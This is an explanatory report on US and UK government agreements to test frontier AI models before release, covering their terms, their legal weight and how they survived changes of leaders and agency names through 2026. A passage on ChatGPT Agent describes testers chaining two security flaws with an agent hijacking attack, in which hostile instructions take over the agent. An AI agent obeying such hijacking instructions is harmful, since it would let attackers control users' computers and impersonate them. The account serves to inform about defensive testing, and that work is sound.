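# Government agreements to test AI models before release, and how they fared through political change

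## What the testing agreements are, and the political changes they met

Under government testing agreements, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) voluntarily let government scientists examine new models before the public can use them. Specialists call this pre-deployment testing, and it covers frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The United States and the United Kingdom each set up a small body to do the testing in November 2023. Within three years, both countries had changed leaders and renamed their testing bodies, the American one twice. Because companies' participation remained voluntary, every change of leader or mandate made it uncertain again whether testing would continue.

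### What a government tester does

A company usually finishes training a model weeks or months before releasing it. In that time, testers connect to the model, which normally stays on the company's own computers, and give it questions and tasks. Some of the questions test for dangerous knowledge, for example whether the model can guide an untrained person through a step in making a chemical or biological weapon. The tasks are practical, such as finding a software flaw and writing code that exploits it.

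Companies train their models to refuse many requests of this kind, and a refusal hides what the model could have done. Testers therefore often want a version with reduced safeguards, in which the company has weakened or removed the refusals. They may also pose as malicious users and try to get round the refusals. This is called red-teaming, which the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) describes as simulating attacks or misuse to work out how to prevent them. The testers tell the company what they found, and the company decides what to change before release.

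The American testers work inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. NIST's current description of their unit, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs them to "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and keeps the evaluations they lead unclassified. The same staff assess foreign models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It was an open-weight model, so anyone could download its trained parameters and test it without Z.ai's permission. The testers can reach an unreleased American model only if its maker gives them access, because the model is on the maker's computers.

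Outsiders cannot easily judge how good the tests are. In July 2026, NDTV reported in *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* that the American body had revealed little about how it evaluates language models. Testing has also become harder because companies now release many models as agents, which carry out a series of actions without a person prompting each one. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check whether the final booking is right, but an agent can pass that check after making a serious mistake along the way, which only someone who reads through every step will notice. The Associated Press also reported that there is no standard process yet for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

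The Associated Press compared AI testing to car safety testing. American government researchers crash cars with dummies inside, publish the data and set national standards. AI testers also measure how a product behaves under stress, but at the manufacturer's invitation and with no national standard to judge the model against.

### Why governments ask and companies agree

Officials want to learn of a dangerous ability before criminals and hostile states can use it. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, early notice leaves time to fix them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes this as the reasoning behind the executive order on AI that President Donald Trump signed in June 2026. The order creates a voluntary partnership in which developers, the government and operators of critical infrastructure look for vulnerabilities and fix them. NIST's testing unit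 is also responsible for assessing the state of international competition and guarding American technology against what NIST regards as burdensome foreign regulation.

A company that signs such an agreement shows an unannounced product to outsiders and may have to delay its release while they test it. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that industry representatives complained about a draft of the June 2026 order, saying a long review before release would slow their products down.

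In return, the company gets access to expertise. NIST's unit works with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies, whose staff know things about weapons that a software company does not. The company also deals with one office instead of many, and can tell customers and critics that somebody outside the firm has looked at the model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, even asked policymakers in 2026 to give the testing body more money and support, the Associated Press reported.

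Companies may also agree to testing because they fear being forced into it, and a company that already cooperates has a better case against compulsion. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to give the American testers early access to their models. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, noted that the news came one day after reports that the Trump administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. The companies had presumably negotiated for longer than a day, so those reports alone cannot explain the agreements.

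Some observers doubt that government testers have a clear job. The heads of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have been promoting independent evaluation firms. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role is left for government testing if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a government has powers over companies that private evaluators lack. A company can limit what a hired evaluator sees or stop using it, and can do much the same to a government tester whose access depends on consent. But in June 2026, according to NDTV, the US government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. That power gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with the government.

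### From the 2023 commitments to the first agreements

The agreements grew out of promises that companies made to the White House under President Joe Biden. On 21 July 2023 his administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. ANSI, the American standards federation, reported in *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) that the companies promised internal and external security testing of their AI systems before release, and would share information with one another, governments and civil society. The White House said in a fact sheet that "independent experts" would do part of the testing and that it would cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and wider effects on society.

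These commitments were loose. WilmerHale's lawyers noted that the companies had not agreed on a common set of tests or benchmarks, so two firms could measure quite different things and both keep the promise. It was also unclear whether the "independent experts" would come from government, universities or private firms. No government testing body existed yet for the companies to invite.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further. According to the law firm Linklaters, it imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers. The administration then set up the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) within NIST. Investing News Network, in *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, dates this to November 2023 and lists the institute's first tasks as assessing risks, publishing safety benchmarks and running a consortium of interested organisations.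 The British government launched its own AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) the same month, around the time of its international summit at Bletchley Park.

The first American agreements followed on 29 August 2024. NIST announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in its release *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what two parties intend to do, and it normally has no legal force. Under these memoranda, US AISI was to receive access to each company's major new models before and after release. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with UK AISI.

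NIST presented the memoranda as building on both the 2023 commitments and Biden's order, but their survival did not depend on the order. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order without anyone else's agreement, and Trump revoked Biden's in January 2025. The memoranda were between the institute and the two companies. OpenAI and Anthropic still had partnerships with the testing body in 2026, when they renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware counted five leading American developers in the scheme by May 2026, the other three being Google, Microsoft and xAI. Its list did not include Amazon, Inflection or Meta, which had also made the 2023 commitments.

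### The political transitions

A political transition can be a change of government, of the leaders responsible for a testing agreement, or of the testing body's mandate. The main transitions between mid-2024 and autumn 2026 are listed below.

| Date | Country | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2024 | UK | Labour wins the general election; Keir Starmer succeeds Rishi Sunak as prime minister the next day |
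| 20 January 2025 | US | Donald Trump succeeds Joe Biden as president and revokes Biden's order on AI |
| February 2025 | UK | The government renames the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | US | The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announces that US AISI will become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| April 2026 | US | Collin Burns becomes director of CAISI and leaves after four days; Chris Fall succeeds him |
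| 2 June 2026 | US | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to offer models for voluntary review |
| 20 July 2026 | US | The Commerce Department confirms Fall's resignation; Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, becomes acting director |
| 20 July 2026 | UK | Andy Burnham succeeds Starmer as prime minister |
| By 12 October 2026 | US | CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

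Burnham's appointment (ABC News, *Andy Burnham becomes UK's next prime minister after meeting with King Charles*, 2026) and Fall's departure (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026) fell on the same day, Monday 20 July 2026, by coincidence. Burnham took office without a general election, since a British governing party can replace its leader, and with him the prime minister, between elections. He was nominated by 379 of Labour's 403 members of parliament in an uncontested race (Legit.ng, *Andy Burnham Becomes UK Prime Minister After Meeting King Charles III*).

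Only two of the events in the table, the British election of 2024 and the American change of president in 2025, brought a different party to power. After January 2025, the American administration and the British governing party stayed the same. Much of the disruption to the American body therefore came from officials in the same administration as the people they replaced or overruled.

The records behind the table vary in quality. Official statements confirm Fall's resignation but give no reason for it. For Burns, the explanation comes from a Washington Post report, relayed in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, that the White House had him removed when it realised he had worked for Anthropic. The exact day of the last renaming is uncertain. *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Trump told agencies to replace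 "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" after a White House lunch with technology executives. The lunch took place on 29 September 2026, and Reuters was using the name CAISSI by 12 October, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In the unit's title, "Super Intelligence" means AI in general, though researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at every mental task.

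A testing body's name is a poor guide to what it does. When NIST (2025) announced that US AISI would become CAISI, it described the unit as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. It now uses the same sentence for CAISSI, with "SI" in place of "AI". Funding may matter more than the name. The Associated Press put the American body's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, though the UK has far fewer leading AI companies.

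### What it means for an agreement to survive

A testing arrangement has four parts that can each last or fail independently: the written agreement, access to the models, feedback and publication, and trust between the parties. The written agreement can remain in force after any of the other three has ended.

The document, meaning the signed text, lasts until one side ends it, its term runs out or the parties replace it. Official announcements usually show which happened. Renegotiation is harder to assess because the parties keep the relationship but change some of its terms. An outsider who cannot read both versions cannot tell how much they kept.

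Access means that testers get to use a particular model early enough, and with its safeguards reduced enough, to learn something. A company might give testers one model for weeks and the next for two days, or not at all, without any change to the memorandum. Companies report some of this in system cards, the documents in which they describe the tests made on a model they release. Otherwise the public depends on the testers' statements and on journalists' sources. A lapse, meaning a period or a release for which agreed or customary access, feedback or publication did not happen, can therefore go unnoticed for months.

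The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the American body had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on the safety of AI systems no longer appeared. This does not show that testing had stopped, because testers can keep sending private findings to a developer after they stop publishing. In that case the company still benefits, but the public has no way of checking.

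Trust is the hardest of the four to observe. A company has to believe that officials will protect its secrets and will not use what they learn against it for unrelated reasons. Officials have to believe that the company is showing them the same model it will release. Anthropic's relationship with the US government shows that a testing agreement can be in place even when trust is low. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its models' restrictions on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". Two lawsuits were still open in May, when the Commerce Department's testers announced that Anthropic had renegotiated its agreement to let them test its models.

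## What the memoranda promise, and who can end them

The full text of the testing agreement that Anthropic kept through its quarrel with the Pentagon does not appear to be public, in either the original or the renegotiated version. The same is true of OpenAI's agreement and those that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made in 2026. Outsiders know the terms from NIST's announcements, the companies' own writing about the work, and spokespeople's remarks to reporters. These summaries leave out clauses that would matter in a dispute, such as how much notice a party must give before leaving.

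The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put its memorandum with OpenAI online. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* shows how soft the language of such documents can be. The two sides "will collaborate to identify opportunities" for using AI in government and business, and the work "may include" certain projects. Secrecy has been more usual in Washington. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

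### The terms of August 2024

NIST describes each memorandum as a "framework" for US AISI to get access to a company's "major new models", both "prior to and following their public release". The institute and the company would also research together how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. NIST says only that US AISI "plans to provide" feedback on safety improvements, and the memoranda may or may not contain a matching clause.

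NIST did not publicly define "major", so outsiders do not know which large new models, small updates and cheaper variants count. It also did not give a minimum number of days for testing before release or mention versions with reduced safeguards. The word "framework" suggests that the parties left such details to be settled for each model.

NIST edited its web announcement on 4 February 2025, two weeks after Trump took office. The edited page has the same sentences on access and joint research as the email bulletin NIST sent when it announced the memoranda, so the new administration's first edit did not change the central promise.

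### What NIST announced in May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described the new agreements as building on the earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme of July 2025. NIST described the terms for all developers together, so it is impossible to tell whether the five companies have identical agreements.

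| Subject | August 2024 announcement | May 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Yes, to "major new models" | Yes |
| Access after release | Yes | Yes |
| Joint research | On measuring capabilities and safety risks, and on reducing the risks | "Targeted research" on capabilities and AI security |
| Reduced safeguards | No mention | Developers "frequently" supply such versions |
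| Classified testing | No mention | The agreements allow for it |
| Other agencies' evaluators | No mention | They may take part, and regularly give feedback through a taskforce |
| Flexibility | No mention | The drafters left room to respond quickly to advances in AI |
| UK AISI | Partner in giving feedback | No mention |
| Stated purpose | AI safety | National security, and knowledge of the state of international competition |

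Some of what looks new in the table's second announcement is older. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company had already given the two governments' testers "completely unprotected versions" of its models, early versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, and the scores those filters produced in real time. NIST's word "frequently" describes a habit and does not establish that any agreement obliges a company to remove safeguards. The interagency taskforce on AI and national security, TRAINS, dates from November 2024, when Biden was still president.

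Classified testing may be a larger step, because evaluators who know how a real weapon works can ask a model questions that they could never write down on an unclassified system. But the results will be hard to share with the public, with a foreign partner, or even with company staff who lack security clearances.

The silence about UK AISI is harder to interpret. In September 2025 NIST (2025) credited CAISI's research with OpenAI and Anthropic partly to UK AISI and described the cooperation as continuing, so the partnership had survived at least CAISI's change of name three months earlier. It is unknown whether the renegotiated memoranda keep a British role.

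A loosely drafted agreement lets testers examine a new kind of product without reopening the text, but it also gives them fewer terms to cite when a company offers a model late.

### When the parties renegotiated

NIST gave no date for the renegotiation. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson who told reporters that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", but the spokesperson gave no date either. If the new versions reflect the Action Plan, as NIST claims, the parties presumably finished them after the plan came out in July 2025. They had certainly finished by 5 May 2026.

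For OpenAI, the evidence points to the start of that period. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), told California's governor on 11 August 2025 that the company had "formally committed" to evaluating its models' national security-related capabilities with CAISI. Introducing the letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had made the commitment "recently" and called the center "new". This wording fits a new agreement signed that summer, but it would also fit the 2024 memorandum described under the testing body's new name.

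One source puts both companies' renegotiations in the same month. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* (Werner, 2024), an article on the website of the consultancy BABL AI, carries an update note dated August 2025. According to the note, CAISI had reaffirmed both partnerships through "new Memoranda of Understanding". The note cites no source, and its writer may have inferred this from OpenAI's statements. Neither company mentioned a new document when both published accounts of their work with CAISI on 12 September 2025. Summer 2025 is therefore the most likely date for OpenAI's renegotiation, while the date of Anthropic's remains uncertain.

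The strength of the Anthropic case as evidence depends on when the company signed its new memorandum. If it signed in the summer of 2025, well before the Pentagon acted against it in March 2026, it was not negotiating with one department while fighting another. The case would then show only that neither side ended the agreement once the fight began. The terms would also have changed about nine months before NIST told the public.

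### Four kinds of obligation

*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the 2024 memoranda as "non-legally binding", and OpenAI calls its arrangements with both governments "voluntary agreements". Neither description settles whether the agreements are legally binding, since people enter contracts voluntarily too. The title "memorandum of understanding" doesn't settle it either. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023), a template for the department's offices, cites a statute as authority and has an outside party pay the department for work, which is close to an ordinary sale.

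To decide whether an agreement is binding, American courts generally look at its substance rather than its title. They ask whether both sides meant to bind themselves, whether each gave something in exchange, and whether the official who signed had the authority to commit the government. NIST's published descriptions of the testing memoranda mention no payment, penalty or deadline, and they use the word "framework". This suggests the memoranda are not binding, but only their texts could confirm it.

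The table compares that kind of memorandum with three other forms an obligation to allow testing could take. The first of the three is the cooperative research and development agreement, a kind of agreement Congress created in 1986 so that federal laboratories could work with outside partners.

| Form | Who the parties are | If the president, the agency's name or its instructions change | Remedy |
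|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | An agency and a company | The document stands, but new officials can reinterpret it, reopen it or drop it | Normally none in court; either side can complain or leave |
| Cooperative research agreement | A federal laboratory and an outside partner | It runs until it expires or one side ends it under its terms | Mostly what the text provides, often negotiation and then termination |
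| Contract | The United States, acting through an agency, and a supplier | The new administration inherits it, and can usually cancel if it pays the supplier's costs | Chiefly money |
| Statutory duty | The legislature imposes it on companies, whose consent is unnecessary | It lasts until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down; officials can neglect to enforce it | Penalties or court orders, as the statute provides |

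Renaming the office makes little difference in any row of the table. The Commerce Department and NIST existed before US AISI and will presumably outlast CAISI, and an office inside a department does not normally make legal commitments separately from the government it belongs to. New instructions matter much more, because an official who receives them can stop asking for models under a memorandum the same day, without having to give the company a legal reason.

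NIST has already used cooperative research agreements, requiring members of its AI safety consortium to sign one. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it cannot give the partner money. The law also lets the laboratory keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years, which gives a company a firmer assurance than a promise in a memorandum. The agreement would still not guarantee testing, because it would normally let either side leave.

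A contract would give the government something closer to a right. If the government agreed to pay for three weeks with each new model and the company failed to deliver, it could refuse to pay or claim its money back. It probably would not get the model in time, because courts usually award money for a broken contract and rarely order a party to carry it out. If officials lost interest, the company could likewise recover its costs but could not make the government test anything.

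A statute applies whether or not a company agrees to it, and the nearest example is in California. When Jackson wrote about the memoranda in August 2024, the state's legislature had just passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. She noted that breaking it would bring penalties, unlike breaking a memorandum. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level", which Jackson took as a dig at the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but a year later he signed SB 53, which imposes safety and disclosure requirements on developers of the most advanced models, as O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) explains. A new president cannot revoke a state law by signing an order, though Congress could override it. SB 53 does not, however, require companies to give government testers access to a model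 before release.

In his August 2025 letter, OpenAI's Lehane asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had entered "a safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency or signed a parallel framework such as the European Union's code of practice. He argued that federal bodies can run tests that a state cannot, because they have access to sensitive information and national security expertise. The proposal would have indirectly given a voluntary memorandum legal weight, since a company that left its memorandum would have lost its protection from state law. It would also have let an unpublished document, which one federal official could rewrite with the company's consent, take the place of a public statute.

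No statute backs CAISI, the testing body. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that it lacked permanent legal standing, and that lawmakers had introduced draft legislation to provide it but had passed nothing. Even if a company signed a binding contract to deliver every model, the Commerce Secretary could still move or dissolve the office whose staff know how to test them.

Many people can therefore end the arrangement. Each company can presumably withdraw, perhaps after a notice period. The head of the testing unit, the director of NIST, the Commerce Secretary and the president can each stop the work in practice, and Congress can stop funding it. UK AISI, which the 2024 announcement named as a partner, is not a party to the American memoranda and could not prevent any of them from ending it.

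### Working through one promise

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 March, and its memorandum contains the 2024 promise of access "prior to and following" release. The company first has to decide whether the model is major. If it decides that it is, giving testers access on either 1 February or the last day of February would satisfy "prior to". After 1 March the testers can keep working on the model. They can use the public version without anybody's permission, so the words "and following" add access that customers lack, such as a version with its safeguards off.

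Tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, give an idea of how useful access is before and after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI received early access in 2025 and used it to learn how the system was built. Its team later attacked the released version and found two security flaws, which they at first thought useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which hostile instructions take control of the agent, and succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. This is OpenAI's own account, and it suggests that the early access proved useful only once the testers could continue working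 after release.

The phrase also presupposes a release. A company can use a model internally for months, and NIST's 2024 summary does not make clear whether the testers could ask for it. Companies have sometimes offered such models. NIST reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that remained unreleased, but it did not state whether the agreements required companies to provide them.

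If a company withheld its model, the testers could ask again, report the refusal to the Commerce Secretary or tell the press. They could also end the memorandum, but that would hurt them more than it would hurt the company. A lawsuit looks hopeless because the memorandum is not binding. The company could also argue that the model was not major, or that testing could begin shortly before the launch. NIST's announcements do not make release conditional on a test or its result. NIST describes the effect of the work as "voluntary product improvements".

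Officials have stronger tools, such as the block on Anthropic's models in June 2026, but these come from other laws. As far as outsiders can tell, the memorandum does not limit them.

The government's side of the promise is just as weak. NIST's wording commits a company to give access but does not clearly commit the government to use it. If a short-staffed testing unit passed over a model, the company could release it on schedule, and its only complaint would be the loss of a free examination by people with unusual expertise.

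Officials could order the agency to stop publishing test results without breaking any term that NIST has made public, because neither announcement promises publication. The 2024 announcement describes feedback to the companies, and the 2026 one adds a "clear understanding in government". The companies could still describe the findings themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in September 2025, so long as their agreements allowed it and nothing in the findings was classified. Members of the public are not parties to the agreements and could not enforce a promise to publish even if there were one. They could file a freedom-of-information request, but the law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which would make up much of a test report.

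The same reasoning applies when officials change who receives the results. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A company that agreed to share its models with a measurement agency might object to the change, but unless its memorandum restricts who may see the findings, it can only share less or leave. No memorandum can take away the protection of the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, whoever is president.

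**If a third government asked for access**, NIST could not simply pass on a model that sits on the company's computers. That government would have to make its own agreement with the company. Test results are easier to share, and the British and American institutes had provided for sharing both results and access. In their partnership of April 2024 they undertook to test models jointly and to "share model access", according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. The first known use of the partnership came before the American memoranda existed. Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet to UK AISI before releasing it in June 2024, and UK AISI passed its results to US AISI under the memorandum between the two institutes, as MeriTalk reported.

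That arrangement covers two governments. If Canada or Japan asked to see the American results, NIST would have to check its memorandum with the company, its duty to protect trade secrets, and whether any of the results were classified. The company could refuse either country access to the model itself without needing a reason.

By September 2026, the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Nothing in NIST's announcements entitles American testers to go first, so the request seems to have relied on the administration's influence over the two companies. Either company could have refused without breaking any published term of its American agreement. Whether it could have agreed without breaking a promise to the British depends on what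 it had signed with them.

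## The US testing body under new orders and new leaders

By September 2026, when the White House wanted American officials to see new models before UK AISI did, the Trump administration had replaced almost everything behind the 2024 memoranda. It had revoked Biden's order and given the testing unit a new mission, and the unit was about to get its third name. The unit had also lost three directors, one of whom had only just started. OpenAI and Anthropic still stayed in the scheme, and three more companies joined.

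### Trump's first orders on AI

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which also cancelled many of Biden's other measures. He notified Congress in a letter of 17 March, which appears in *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025). The letter cites two laws on national emergencies because Biden had used emergency powers for part of his order.

The revocation ended Biden's requirement that developers of the most powerful models report to the government on their training and the results of their own safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required these reports regularly, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump took office.

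The testing unit had a different legal basis. Biden's order did not mention US AISI, which the Commerce Department created afterwards as an office of NIST. NIST's authority to study AI comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, in which Congress directed it to develop standards and measurements for AI systems. After the revocation, the testers, who were NIST employees, still had their jobs and could still lawfully work with willing companies, but the president who had wanted the work done had left office.

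Trump signed a second order, Executive Order 14179, on 23 January. The order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's "dominance" in AI, according to the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, and gave the president's advisers 180 days to produce a plan. Agencies also had to identify what they had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. This instruction reached far beyond testing. AILA's *Federal Agencies, FR Regulations & Notices*, a digest for immigration lawyers, described it as unclear whether the government would withdraw certain visa policies for skilled foreigners. The memoranda were also at risk, since NIST had presented them as building on Biden's order.

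More than four months passed before officials announced what they would do with US AISI. In that time, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have complained of a missed test, and neither announced that it was leaving its agreement. This is only weak evidence that nothing changed for them, because a company whose tests had stopped would have had little reason to tell the public and even less reason to criticise a new administration.

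### Lutnick's mission for CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that he planned to "reform" the institute into CAISI. "For far too long," he argued in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." He promised that innovators would be free of "these standards", and that CAISI would evaluate and "enhance" American innovation while keeping commercial AI systems secure by "our national security standards".

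Lutnick did not name any censorship or regulation by US AISI. The institute tested models by agreement and wrote voluntary guidance, and it had no power to censor or regulate anyone. His complaint makes more sense as an attack on Biden's AI policy as a whole, including the reporting duty that Trump had already revoked.

Paulo Carvao (2025), a commentator at Harvard's Kennedy School, called the language "somewhat contradictory" the next day, because Lutnick promised both to apply national security standards and to stop them from limiting innovators. A month later Carvao was more critical, describing the renaming as a pivot from an idea of AI governance concerned with long-term risk and public accountability to one that puts innovation, speed and global competitiveness first.

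Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, took the opposite view. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie described the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" and credited the continuity to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public.

The statement's list of tasks gives each of them some support. One of the six tasks the Commerce Department gave CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. US AISI had been doing similar work under the memoranda. That month, NIST told its outside advisory committee that CAISI would stay within NIST. In May 2026 Tom's Hardware judged that the unit's central function had remained largely the same.

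Other tasks more clearly reflected the new administration's priorities. CAISI was to look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in the AI products of American adversaries, track how widely people were adopting foreign AI, and help secure American "dominance" of international AI standards. The statement did not mention AI's wider effects on society, which the White House had included in the 2023 commitments, and the word "safety" appeared only in the institute's old name. It also included no promise to publish results, which gave Carvao grounds for worrying about accountability, although NIST's 2024 announcement of the memoranda had not included one either.

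OpenAI adapted quickly, and within ten weeks it cited its commitment to CAISI in its letter to California's governor as a reason for the state not to regulate it. A company seeking protection from state regulation had good reason to treat the renamed body as a serious federal partner, so the letter is better evidence of OpenAI's interests than of how well the testing was going.

### What a "primary point of contact" does

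Lutnick's statement made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. The office had nearly the same role under Biden, and Trump's officials kept it. In October 2024, Biden had signed a national security memorandum that made the office, then called US AISI, the government's main contact with private developers for voluntary testing before and after release.

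For example, when a company plans to launch a model in a month, it tells CAISI, and the two agree on which version the testers will use and for how long. If the model might help somebody build a chemical weapon, CAISI can bring in specialists from the Energy or Defense departments and give the company their findings along with its own. Without CAISI, the company would have to settle secrecy and timing with each department separately, and a department that had not heard about the launch would miss the chance to test the model beforehand.

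The statement told CAISI to coordinate with other agencies but gave it no authority over them, so they could still bypass this channel and deal with companies themselves. In April 2026 the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's unreleased model Mythos Preview, even though the department had designated the company a supply chain risk. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites Axios for this account.

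The role also covers testing and research, so a company that wants to sell to the government or contest a restriction has to talk to somebody else, sometimes in the same department. Lutnick's statement named the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, among the Commerce offices CAISI would regularly work with. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. A company that shows CAISI an unreleased model is therefore showing it to part of a department that can restrict the model's sale. That can affect how frank the company is, even if the department has never misused a test result.

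### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published the plan that Trump had ordered in January. Three of his advisers wrote it: Michael Kratsios, his science adviser; David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised him on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser. Tom's Hardware reported that the plan included CAISI in an "AI evaluations ecosystem" and assigned it to lead assessments of models that bear on national security. The plan described those assessments as partnerships with developers, so it did not make testing compulsory. It also made it a government priority to recruit leading AI researchers for CAISI and other bodies.

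The plan gave CAISI some political protection, because closing the unit would now have contradicted the president's own programme. Until then, the testers had depended on an institution that Trump inherited from Biden and on a statement from one cabinet secretary. The protection was limited because the plan was an unfunded policy statement that Trump or a later president could drop.

Regulators were also told to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems, which may matter more to companies in the long run. Under the 2024 memoranda, tests were supposed to lead to suggestions that a developer could accept or refuse. If a regulator relied on CAISI's results, a company might have volunteered evidence against itself. Tom's Hardware reported no instance of this, and the plan's "evaluations" could also be tests that regulators ran themselves. Even so, a careful company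 lawyer would want a renegotiated memorandum to settle who may use the findings.

The plan had the clearest documented effect on the agreements of any change in the testing body's authority, because OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit it.

### Elizabeth Kelly's departure and the threatened cuts

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of US AISI, led it when it signed the 2024 memoranda. On 5 February 2025, 16 days after Trump's inauguration, she announced that she was leaving. She later joined Anthropic, one of the two companies whose models the institute had arranged to test.

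Two weeks after her announcement, journalists citing unnamed sources reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, recent recruits whom the government can dismiss more easily than established staff. The threat was serious for US AISI, which was little more than a year old and had hired most of its staff recently. The reports described only a plan, and no official figure for how many of the institute's staff NIST eventually dismissed appears to be public.

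Lutnick's June statement did not name a new director, but CAISI continued its technical work with companies, including tests of ChatGPT Agent that summer. Those tests depended on engineers on each side who knew whom to call. A memorandum can apparently work for some time without a prominent director if enough of those engineers stay. The public record is too thin to show whether companies got fewer or slower tests than a fully staffed institute would have given them.

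### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but he lasted four days in the job. Tom's Hardware reported that he had moved across the country and given up his equity in Anthropic to take it.

Accounts of Burns's removal conflict. On 23 April sources told Mitchell, a correspondent for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that the Commerce Department had picked somebody else while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and explained only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. A note at the end of Mitchell's article acknowledges that an earlier version had described Burns as leaving CAISI.

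According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign because of his past at Anthropic. The Associated Press later wrote that he had been hired and then fired within days.

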